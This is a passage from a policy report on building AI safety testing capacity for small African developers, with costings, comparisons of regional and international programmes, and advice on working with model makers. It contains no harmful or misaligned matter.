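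The African Union's 2024 AI strategy had already called for an annual conference on AI safety, similar to the proposed yearly forum. The Union has also appointed advisers on AI, peace and security, but that work is not closely related to products such as chatbots and credit scores. According to Capital FM's *Africa is racing to write AI rules, but who are they for?*, the strategy's first phase covers 2025–2026 and its midterm review is due in 2027. The review would be a natural time to add measures for developers.

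| Proposal or programme | Who it serves first | What a small developer would receive | Cost | Time to first use | Who controls it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-point plan | Governments and the public | Tests of local models | No figure | No date | African Union and a new institute | Institute not yet open |
| Council working group and task force | Governments | Standards to meet; some research | No figure | Group was to start at once | Africa AI Council | Council exists, but has no safety theme |
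| Partnership on AI's strategies | Governments and testing firms | Free tools; perhaps a matched tester | Depends on the country | Tools available now | Each government | Singapore's matching pilot |
| Rwanda's shared testing | African governments | Results on base models, if published | No figure | No date | Rwandan government | None |
| Eswatini centre | Standards staff, auditors and regulators | Training and test methods | No figure | Laboratory has no date | Standards authority and AICE Africa | Launched only |
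| Cape Town hub | Researchers, students and officials | Red-teaming methods | No figure | During a plan that runs to 2028 | University, under a UK–Canada programme | Research under way; no results for products |
| ILINA and AI Safety South Africa | New researchers | Possible recruits | Mostly grants | Now | Non-profits | Trained people; effect on products unknown |
| India's shared GPUs | Indian start-ups and researchers | Cheap computing | Under $1 an hour | Now | Indian government | In use; effect on safety unknown |

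### What an institute costs

Dias contrasts initial trust and safety allocations of about $2 million in India and $7 million in Brazil with far larger 2025 figures for AI safety institutes elsewhere: $82 million in the United States, $65 million in Britain, $51 million in the EU and $36.5 million in Canada. These figures are less comparable than they look. The American figure comes from a budget request, and the year before, Congress had allowed the institute at most $10 million. The Canadian figure matches the 50 million Canadian dollars that the government promised over five years, or about $7 million a year. India's money is also part of a five-year programme. The EU's figure is for its AI Office, which enforces the AI Act as well as studying safety.

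The British figure is now too low. The institute has since put its annual funding at £66 million, or nearly $90 million. Britain spends far more than the others, but an African institute could do useful work on a budget closer to Canada's.

Shared language tests would take only a small part of that. If an institute commissioned 3,000 questions about products' likely harms in each of 25 languages, the 75,000 questions would cost $37,500 at the $0.50 per question that TukaBench paid for translation. Having a second speaker check each one for $0.20 would add $15,000. Even if specialists, coordination and corrections multiplied the total by ten, it would be about $525,000, roughly 7% of what Canada spends on its institute in a year.

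An institute could also keep some test questions secret, which a public competition like the one run by GSMA and Zindi can't do. A start-up would send in its product, and the institute would test it on the secret questions and return the failures. Model makers couldn't train on the questions, and the start-up couldn't tune its product to pass them.

### One regional institute or several national ones?

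The best argument for working regionally is that countries share languages. People speak Hausa in Nigeria, Niger and several neighbouring countries, and Swahili across much of East Africa, so separate national institutes would pay for the same tests several times over. Specialists are also scarce. In allAfrica's *Rwanda: From Policy to People* (2026), the columnist Carl Mabuka recalls looking in Kigali for someone to fine-tune a model for Kinyarwanda and finding two people, both booked for the year. A country with two such specialists can't easily staff an institute, and if the institute hired both, local start-ups would have nobody to do this work.

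Wiaterek and colleagues add that a regional body could act sooner, since building national AI governance takes 12 to 24 months or more. The evidence so far does not support this. African leaders endorsed the Council in April 2025, but it had no members until November, and by then a single university had opened its hub.

National bodies can handle law and local services better than regional ones. A regional laboratory in Kigali could send invented test questions anywhere, but it might not be able to receive real messages from Kenyan patients, for the same legal reasons that stopped AICE from moving data. Its staff would also know less about which clinics near Kano are open at night, and it would have no power to order a lender in Accra to fix a faulty credit score.

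Politics could also limit who would use a laboratory hosted by a single country. A Congolese start-up might well refuse to hand its product to a laboratory run by the Rwandan government, given the conflict between the two countries. Nigeria and South Africa may not want to depend on a Rwandan government laboratory either.

The most workable arrangement is probably a shared regional library of tests, with universities and standards bodies in several countries each maintaining the tests for the languages their staff speak. If one partner lost its funding or its government's goodwill, developers could still use the others' tests. The weakness is coordination, because the partners can easily produce incompatible grading schemes. They would need to agree on labels and passing rules before anyone wrote a question.

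Regional cooperation could also save developers from repeating paperwork. Nsengiyumva argued that an application licensed in Rwanda "should not have to be argued again in 54 jurisdictions". If approval took ten staff days per country, a team entering five countries would spend 50 days on it, and mutual recognition would save 40 of them. Those 40 days are a third of the 120 that the Hausa team needs for all its work before wide release. But countries should recognise only the parts of a test that also apply in their own country. A check on how a product stores passwords is valid anywhere, but a good test result in Kinyarwanda is not evidence of how the product performs in Hausa.

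### Training people or paying for tests?

Dias reports that developing countries keep losing skilled professionals to richer ones that offer higher pay and better careers. This favors paying for tests over training people, since a finished test remains available when people leave, but an invented example suggests that the effect is smaller than it seems.

Suppose it costs $10,000 to train a tester, who then earns $15,000 a year and helps ten teams a year for three years. The total is $55,000 for 30 teams, or about $1,830 per team. If half of all trainees emigrate as soon as they qualify, the average trainee costs $32,500 and helps 15 teams, or about $2,170 per team. Emigration raises the cost per team by less than a fifth, because trainees who leave don't draw a salary. In both cases the salary costs more than the training, but training programmes rarely cover it, so they do little for a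 start-up that can't afford to hire a trained tester.

The calculation leaves out some of the damage from emigration. If the only person who understands a product's alerts moves abroad, the team may keep running the product for months without anyone checking them. A programme can reduce this risk by training two people from each team and having them write down how the tests work. It can also teach skills that employers abroad pay less for. For example, a schoolteacher in Sokoto who learns to grade Hausa answers gets fewer foreign job offers than a machine-learning engineer.

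For most small teams, money for tests should come first. The Hausa team spends most of its testing budget on paying people, and it could spend a grant the same way within weeks. Training testers is a better investment when many teams share each tester, as in Singapore's matching scheme. It is also the only remedy in countries where nobody can run a test.

### Foreign funding and independence

Foreign money supports much of the work that has begun. Britain and Canada fund the AI for Development programme, which includes the Cape Town hub, and Google's charity is a partner in the wider effort behind the AI Evidence Alliance. Many of these projects would not exist without such money, and African budgets are unlikely to replace it soon.

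The obvious danger is that the funder will choose what the hub works on. British and Canadian officials spoke at the hub's launch, and Matthew Smith of IDRC, which helps run the programme, co-wrote the five-point plan. None of this suggests improper influence, but an organisation that depends on one programme will find it hard to work on harms that the programme's managers consider unimportant. It is also exposed to decisions unrelated to AI. Britain, for example, is cutting its aid budget from 0.5% to 0.3% of national income by 2027, a year before the hub's plan ends.

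African control does not guarantee independence. Seven of the Africa AI Council's 15 members are government ministers, and two others are executives of Google and Microsoft. A task force under the Council might have to criticise a minister's welfare system or a language model made by a member's company. Rwanda's agency would face a similar problem if it tested software that its own government had bought.

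According to The Standard's *Who gets a say as Africa races to write AI rules?*, the new Africa Public Interest AI Council has support from Open Society Foundations, but its founders say it will operate independently of funders, governments and companies. That promise will be more credible if the council publishes something its funder dislikes. The council does not plan to run projects, so it won't test chatbots for developers. But Capital FM reports that it will advise on philanthropic priorities, and it could use that role to argue for funding for testing.

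The terms of a laboratory's funding matter more than which country it comes from. The laboratory should have several funders and publish its contracts, and no funder should be able to delay results or choose which models to test. Any payment from a company whose model is being tested should go into a common pool.

### Getting the help to product teams

Programmes tend to favour researchers and officials because universities know how to train students, ministries want briefings, and funders can count workshops and papers more easily than the dangerous answers a programme prevented. Start-ups may not ask for safety help either. In allAfrica's *Rwanda: Early-Stage Startups Highlight Gaps New Ai Agency Could Solve* (2026), young Rwandan firms called for better infrastructure and more private-sector opportunities. A testing service that ignored those needs would probably have few customers, so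 it could offer free computing for fine-tuning to firms that agree to retest their models afterwards.

Proposals aimed at officials and researchers can still help developers indirectly. A regulator who understands AI is less likely to demand useless documents, and research on African languages may improve the next base model. But these benefits are slow and uncertain, and a team whose grant lasts a year can't wait for them.

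A small testing fund would reach product teams sooner. At $1,652 per team, a full round of testing for 300 teams would cost about $496,000, and adding the 25-language tests would bring the total to just over $1 million. That is about 1% of the $100 million that the Africa AI Council has proposed for technical assistance, and 300 teams is more than the 2025 count of AI start-ups in South Africa, Kenya, Nigeria and Egypt. The estimate excludes the hours that each team's own nurse or farming expert would spend.

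The fund should pay graders directly from a shared pool, because a team that chose its own graders could hire friends who would give it a good result. Each team would be told about its failures privately and have time to fix them. In return, the team would let the fund publish an anonymous summary, even if the product failed or the company closed. Researchers would then have records of failures that small projects almost never write up.

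## How does this work fit into international AI safety efforts?

Records of failures help most when they reach the companies that train the base models, because a fix by those companies protects every product built on the next version. Several international bodies could pass them on, but most work mainly for governments and offer small developers little direct help.

| Body | Who takes part | What a small developer can get from it |
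|---|---|---|
| Network of government AI institutes | Nine countries and the EU | Testing guidance, and the Swahili prompts from the joint test |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Governments, companies and civil society | A chance to send written comments |
| UN scientific panel | 40 scientists | Evidence to cite in grant applications |
| New Delhi commitments | Major AI companies | Results by language, where companies publish them |
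| International AI Safety Report 2026 | Over 100 experts | Background on what base models can do and how they fail |
| Global South Network for Trustworthy AI | Research groups in Asia, Africa and Latin America | Shared test methods and possible partners |

### Guidance from the government institutes

The international network of AI safety institutes began in November 2024 with Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. Kenya was the only African member, according to Kenya News Agency's *Ambassador Thigo Leads Kenya's Participation in Historic AI Safety Network Launch*. In December 2025 the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents this as a stronger focus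 on the science of testing. Kenya's membership does not entitle a Nairobi start-up to have its product tested, but the start-up can read the network's guidance for free.

Members of the NAAIMES network completed their first best-practice document when they met in Seoul in July 2026 (NAAIMES, 2026). It is for outside evaluators, and part of it explains how to get a model's best performance, which helps when the concern is what an attacker could achieve. A health team, however, needs to know how its assistant performs in ordinary use. The members' earlier statement, UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, accepts testing for either, as long as the approach fits the purpose of the test. It also calls for tests to consider different languages and cultures, and for quality checks even when money is short.

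France's institute has the most practical advice for a small team. As UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises it, evaluators with few resources should first ask what decision a test will inform and which results would change the next step. They should then start with light tests and test in more depth only where they find a problem. The invented Hausa team, for example, should skip any test whose result wouldn't change what it does next.

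### The UN processes and the Safety Report

The first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas where the co-chairs saw agreement: building capacity and access, closing gaps in computing and skills, protecting human rights (especially children's), and cooperating across borders. None of this requires developers to test their models in languages such as Hausa or to respond to complaints. The next session is in New York in May 2027.

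A smaller meeting in Geneva the next day was more relevant to developers' work. Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026) reports that participants launched a project on building human rights checks into the design of AI products. A four-person team could use the project's results if they are short enough.

The UN's scientific panel on AI assesses evidence but does not prescribe policy, and eight of its 40 members come from African countries. Its *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) concludes that models produce unsafe output more readily in low-resource languages than in English. It also gives examples of machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, that turned smallpox into syphilis and gonorrhoea into diabetes. The panel considers AI systems unready for high-stakes use unless someone has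 adapted, constrained and tested them for the local language and culture. A team can cite that conclusion to a funder who doubts that testing in Hausa needs its own budget.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on the abilities, risks and safety of general-purpose models. Governments at the 2023 AI summit in Bletchley, England, commissioned the series of reports. Yoshua Bengio chairs the report and co-chairs the UN panel, which cites the report repeatedly, so agreement between the two is not independent confirmation. *Kenya moves towards AI policy as new report shows growing capabilities* (Kimaiyo, 2026) reports that a meeting at Daystar University in Kenya discussed the safety report's main findings in September 2026. Abhishek Singh of India's AI mission said at the New Delhi summit that identifying risks is not enough, because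 countries also need the tools to test for them.

### The New Delhi commitments and the Global South networks

Digital Watch reports that, according to Singh, the companies behind leading models agreed at India's AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026 to share data on how people use AI and to develop multilingual performance benchmarks. Better benchmarks would help the Hausa team shortlist base models. But a model can become more dangerous in a language even as its performance in that language improves, as Grok did in Amharic. The companies should therefore also publish the share of harmful answers in each language. In a submission to the UN Dialogue, the African Observatory on Responsible AI said that stronger implementation of the commitments was essential.

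Research groups from India, Brazil and Africa launched the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI at the same summit. Urvashi Aneja, whose organisation Digital Futures Lab is a founding partner, argued that many countries will not have their own safety institutes soon, and that local civil society groups see risks that laboratory tests miss. The network planned five projects for its first year:

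- multilingual benchmarks
- a classification of harms related to gender, to support an incident database
- work on public procurement
- evaluation methods, starting with effects on jobs
- tests of health information systems.

The health project is the closest to the Hausa team's work, although Aneja described it as a study of whether existing tools serve clinicians.

Several similar networks have started at about the same time. Balaraman Ravindran, who sits on the UN panel and whose centre at IIT Madras helped found the new network, warned at the launch that they need to coordinate rather than compete. JKUAT, a Kenyan university, announced in July that it had joined another, the UN-supported AI Capacity Development Network. The Manushya Foundation, a civil society group, calls the UN panel redundant because UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union already cover its subject. This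 duplication takes up small teams' time. Sending one person to two-day meetings of four different bodies would take eight staff days, more than half of what the Hausa team set aside for its whole design stage.

### What small developers can supply

The UN panel and Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) both call for tests of whole applications, not just the models inside them. Small developers build those applications, and they often know things that the maker of the base model can't find out. The maker of an open-weight model can't see how people use downloaded copies. Even a company that receives every message through its API doesn't learn what happens afterwards, such as when a mother follows an application's advice to visit a clinic and finds it closed.

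The Hausa team's incident plan already includes telling the model's maker how often a fault occurs, and the report would be more useful if it compared Hausa with English. If a particular version of the model missed 12 of 100 messages about convulsions in Hausa and one of 100 in English, the maker could see that the weakness is probably in how the model handles Hausa, and could check whether a fix works.

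Few of these reports become public. At an African roundtable in New Delhi, the policy researcher Chinasa Okolo said that searching AI incident databases for "Africa" returns results about African Americans, according to Digital Watch's *Toward Collective Action* (2026). She argued that without local cases, African governments lack the evidence to write suitable rules. Small developers could supply some of these cases if they remove anything that identifies a user.

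Sharing tests is harder because they stop being valid tests once a model's maker trains on them. The Hausa team could share half of its 300 emergency prompts with the maker and keep the rest secret to check the next version. Canada's institute similarly recommends being open about methods but withholding details that would help attackers or leak test questions into training data.

Sharing prompts with AI companies also raises a question of fairness. Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, told the roundtable that Africa should not accept systems that extract its data while the value goes elsewhere. A team that spends $840 on prompts and gives them to one of the world's richest companies is doing unpaid work for it. The team could reasonably ask for API credits, a named contact or a share of the test results in return.

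### What small developers need from model makers

Open-weight models are easy to access, but some API models are expensive. As of 2025, OpenAI offered approved researchers up to $1,000 in API credits, and Anthropic gave free credits for research on safety and alignment. At $172 a round, $1,000 would cover the Hausa team's computing for five full rounds of testing, but the credits could not be used to pay people to write prompts or grade answers. Both schemes were for research, so a start-up testing its own product might need a university partner. The UN panel suggests cheaper API access and computing credits for local developers, which would suit such a start-up better.

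In her brief on AI assurance, Dias asks companies to give outside testers access to relevant data, models and documentation. For the Hausa team, the most valuable document would be one page stating how much Hausa the model's maker used in safety training, who checked it, and how many Hausa test answers were harmful.

Notice of changes matters mainly to API users, since a downloaded model stays the same. In 2025 Anthropic's policy was to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. The Hausa team could rerun its prompts in that time, but not its closed pilot and supervised launch, which take at least 12 weeks (84 days). No notice period would have helped in June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models. A team that relies on an API should therefore test a second model before it needs one.

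Reporting channels tend to suit security researchers better than health workers. Google's rewards programme for AI flaws, opened in October 2025, excluded harmful or false content, which Google asked people to report through the feedback tools in its products. Meta provided a web form for problematic output from its Llama models. Companies change such terms often, so a team should read the current ones before choosing a supplier. It could also report a real fault to each candidate in Hausa and see whether anyone replies, since a form is of little use if nobody at the company can read the language.

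A regional organisation could make reports harder to ignore. It could collect them from many teams, have native speakers confirm them, and send the maker a single report showing that the same fault affects, say, 30 products. Security researchers often give a company about 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. The organisation could set a similar deadline for faults such as missed danger signs, but it should keep instructions for causing harm private.

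### Which parts of the largest laboratories' frameworks transfer

The largest laboratories have published safety frameworks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. A typical framework names a dangerous capability, such as giving substantial help with building a biological weapon. The company tests new models for it and applies stricter safeguards to any model that reaches a set threshold. The UN panel notes that companies define these thresholds themselves, without standard tests or outside verification.

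A four-person team has little use for most of this. It did not train its base model, and fine-tuning on health advice in Hausa is very unlikely to add such a capability. Elaborate protection against theft of the model's parameters is pointless when anyone can download them. The thresholds also describe disasters on a national or global scale, so they, like the definition of severe risk, would not cover slow harm from the Hausa assistant.

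Orembo argues that safety rules assume working courts and a working press. Transparency reports also depend on them. Where these are weak, a team that publishes its failures may face no consequences, and its users may never hear about the failures. A phone number on the clinic wall will probably protect those users better than a published report.

A small team can still use the frameworks' basic method, which is to set conditions before seeing the results, retest after every important change, and give a named person the power to stop a release. The Hausa team's stage gates already work this way. The team can also write its own system card, the document in which a laboratory describes a model's tests and known weaknesses. One page in Hausa and English would be enough. It would cover what the assistant is for, which dialects the team tested, how often it failed and whom to call. A team that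 publishes a modified version of a very capable model needs much more of the original frameworks, including tests for dangerous capabilities.

### The dispute over representation

The most quoted figure in this dispute comes from the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI, which examined seven non-UN AI governance initiatives in 2024. Dias reports that only seven countries took part in all of them, while 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, took part in none. The first number is less informative than it seems, because one of the initiatives was the G7's, and the G7 has only seven member countries.

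The second number is more serious, but people overstate what it shows. The UN panel describes the 118 countries as "not engaged in major AI governance discussions", which is a broader claim than that they were absent from seven initiatives. The number is also out of date as a measure of attendance. If all 163 delegations in Geneva came from the UN's 193 member states, only 30 states were missing, so at least 88 of the 118 must have attended.

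Countries that attend international AI safety meetings do not necessarily help decide what gets tested. Orembo reports that a delegate from Pakistan said in Geneva that a small group of countries and companies writes the safety standards. Costa Rica's science minister said that evidence about AI's risks is concentrated in the same places as AI infrastructure. Kenya is still the only developing country in the network of safety institutes, although Dias notes that India and China have their own safety institutes or agencies. The African Observatory says that small firms building AI locally are among the groups missing from these discussions, and it asks for travel money and meetings in African cities.

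However, a few capable testers can serve many countries, so more seats would not automatically produce better tests. The World Health Organization, for example, assesses some medicines centrally, and governments that could not repeat the work rely on its results. If each of Africa's 54 countries spent $7 million a year on an institute, as Canada does, the annual total would be $378 million, much of it spent on duplicate tests. Companies are also more likely to open an unreleased model to a few trusted institutes than to dozens. Orembo accepts part of this argument, since she proposes a single institute under the African Union that would pool scarce experts. Rwanda's offer to host shared testing rests on the same reasoning.

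The comparison with medicines works only for some tests. An institute in London can test whether a model can design a toxic agent, and the result also applies in Lagos. But it can't judge whether an answer in Hausa would reassure a frightened grandmother into waiting unless it employs people who understand her. Natasha Crampton of Microsoft said at the New Delhi launch that the hard part is extending careful, community-led testing to thousands of languages. Large institutes could run the computers and negotiate access to models, while local groups write the questions and decide what counts as harm. Kenyan users would probably benefit more from a say in which models and measures the next joint test uses than from another seat at a summit.

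Representation also affects bargaining power. Dias warns that a developing country that imposes its own testing rules could face trade threats, as the EU has over its AI Act, and be unable to withstand them. A group of countries would be harder to threaten. In September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most capable models and a possible international body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). If such a body is created, whoever chooses the languages it tests in will influence which faults companies have to fix.

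### How to tell whether participation changes the models

Counts of delegates, networks and signed commitments can't show whether a model has become safer in a language such as Hausa. The African Observatory suggests that the UN Dialogue track and publish whose input shaped its final decisions. Companies could similarly publish, for each language, how many failure reports they received, how many they confirmed and how many of those failures they fixed in the next version.

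An improvement in Hausa alone would be weak evidence that the reports helped, because models may get better at Hausa as their makers add more Hausa text. A fairer test would compare a language whose developers sent reports with a similar one whose developers did not, using prompts that the model's maker has never seen. If the share of dangerous answers fell from 20% to 10% in Hausa after a year of reports, and from 20% to 16% in Yoruba without any, the extra fall of six percentage points would be evidence that the reports helped. That difference could still be due to chance with 300 prompts in each language, but probably not with 1,000.

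The comparison could still mislead if the company had improved its model's Hausa for commercial reasons, so the researchers should also look for a documented link between a report and a change. The best evidence would be a case in which testers in Kano found that a model missed convulsions, its maker delayed the release or retrained the model because of that finding, and the model then passed the testers' secret prompts. Nobody appears to have published such a case. The joint test can't provide one because the institutes tested only one version of each model, so they couldn't see whether its maker fixed anything afterwards.
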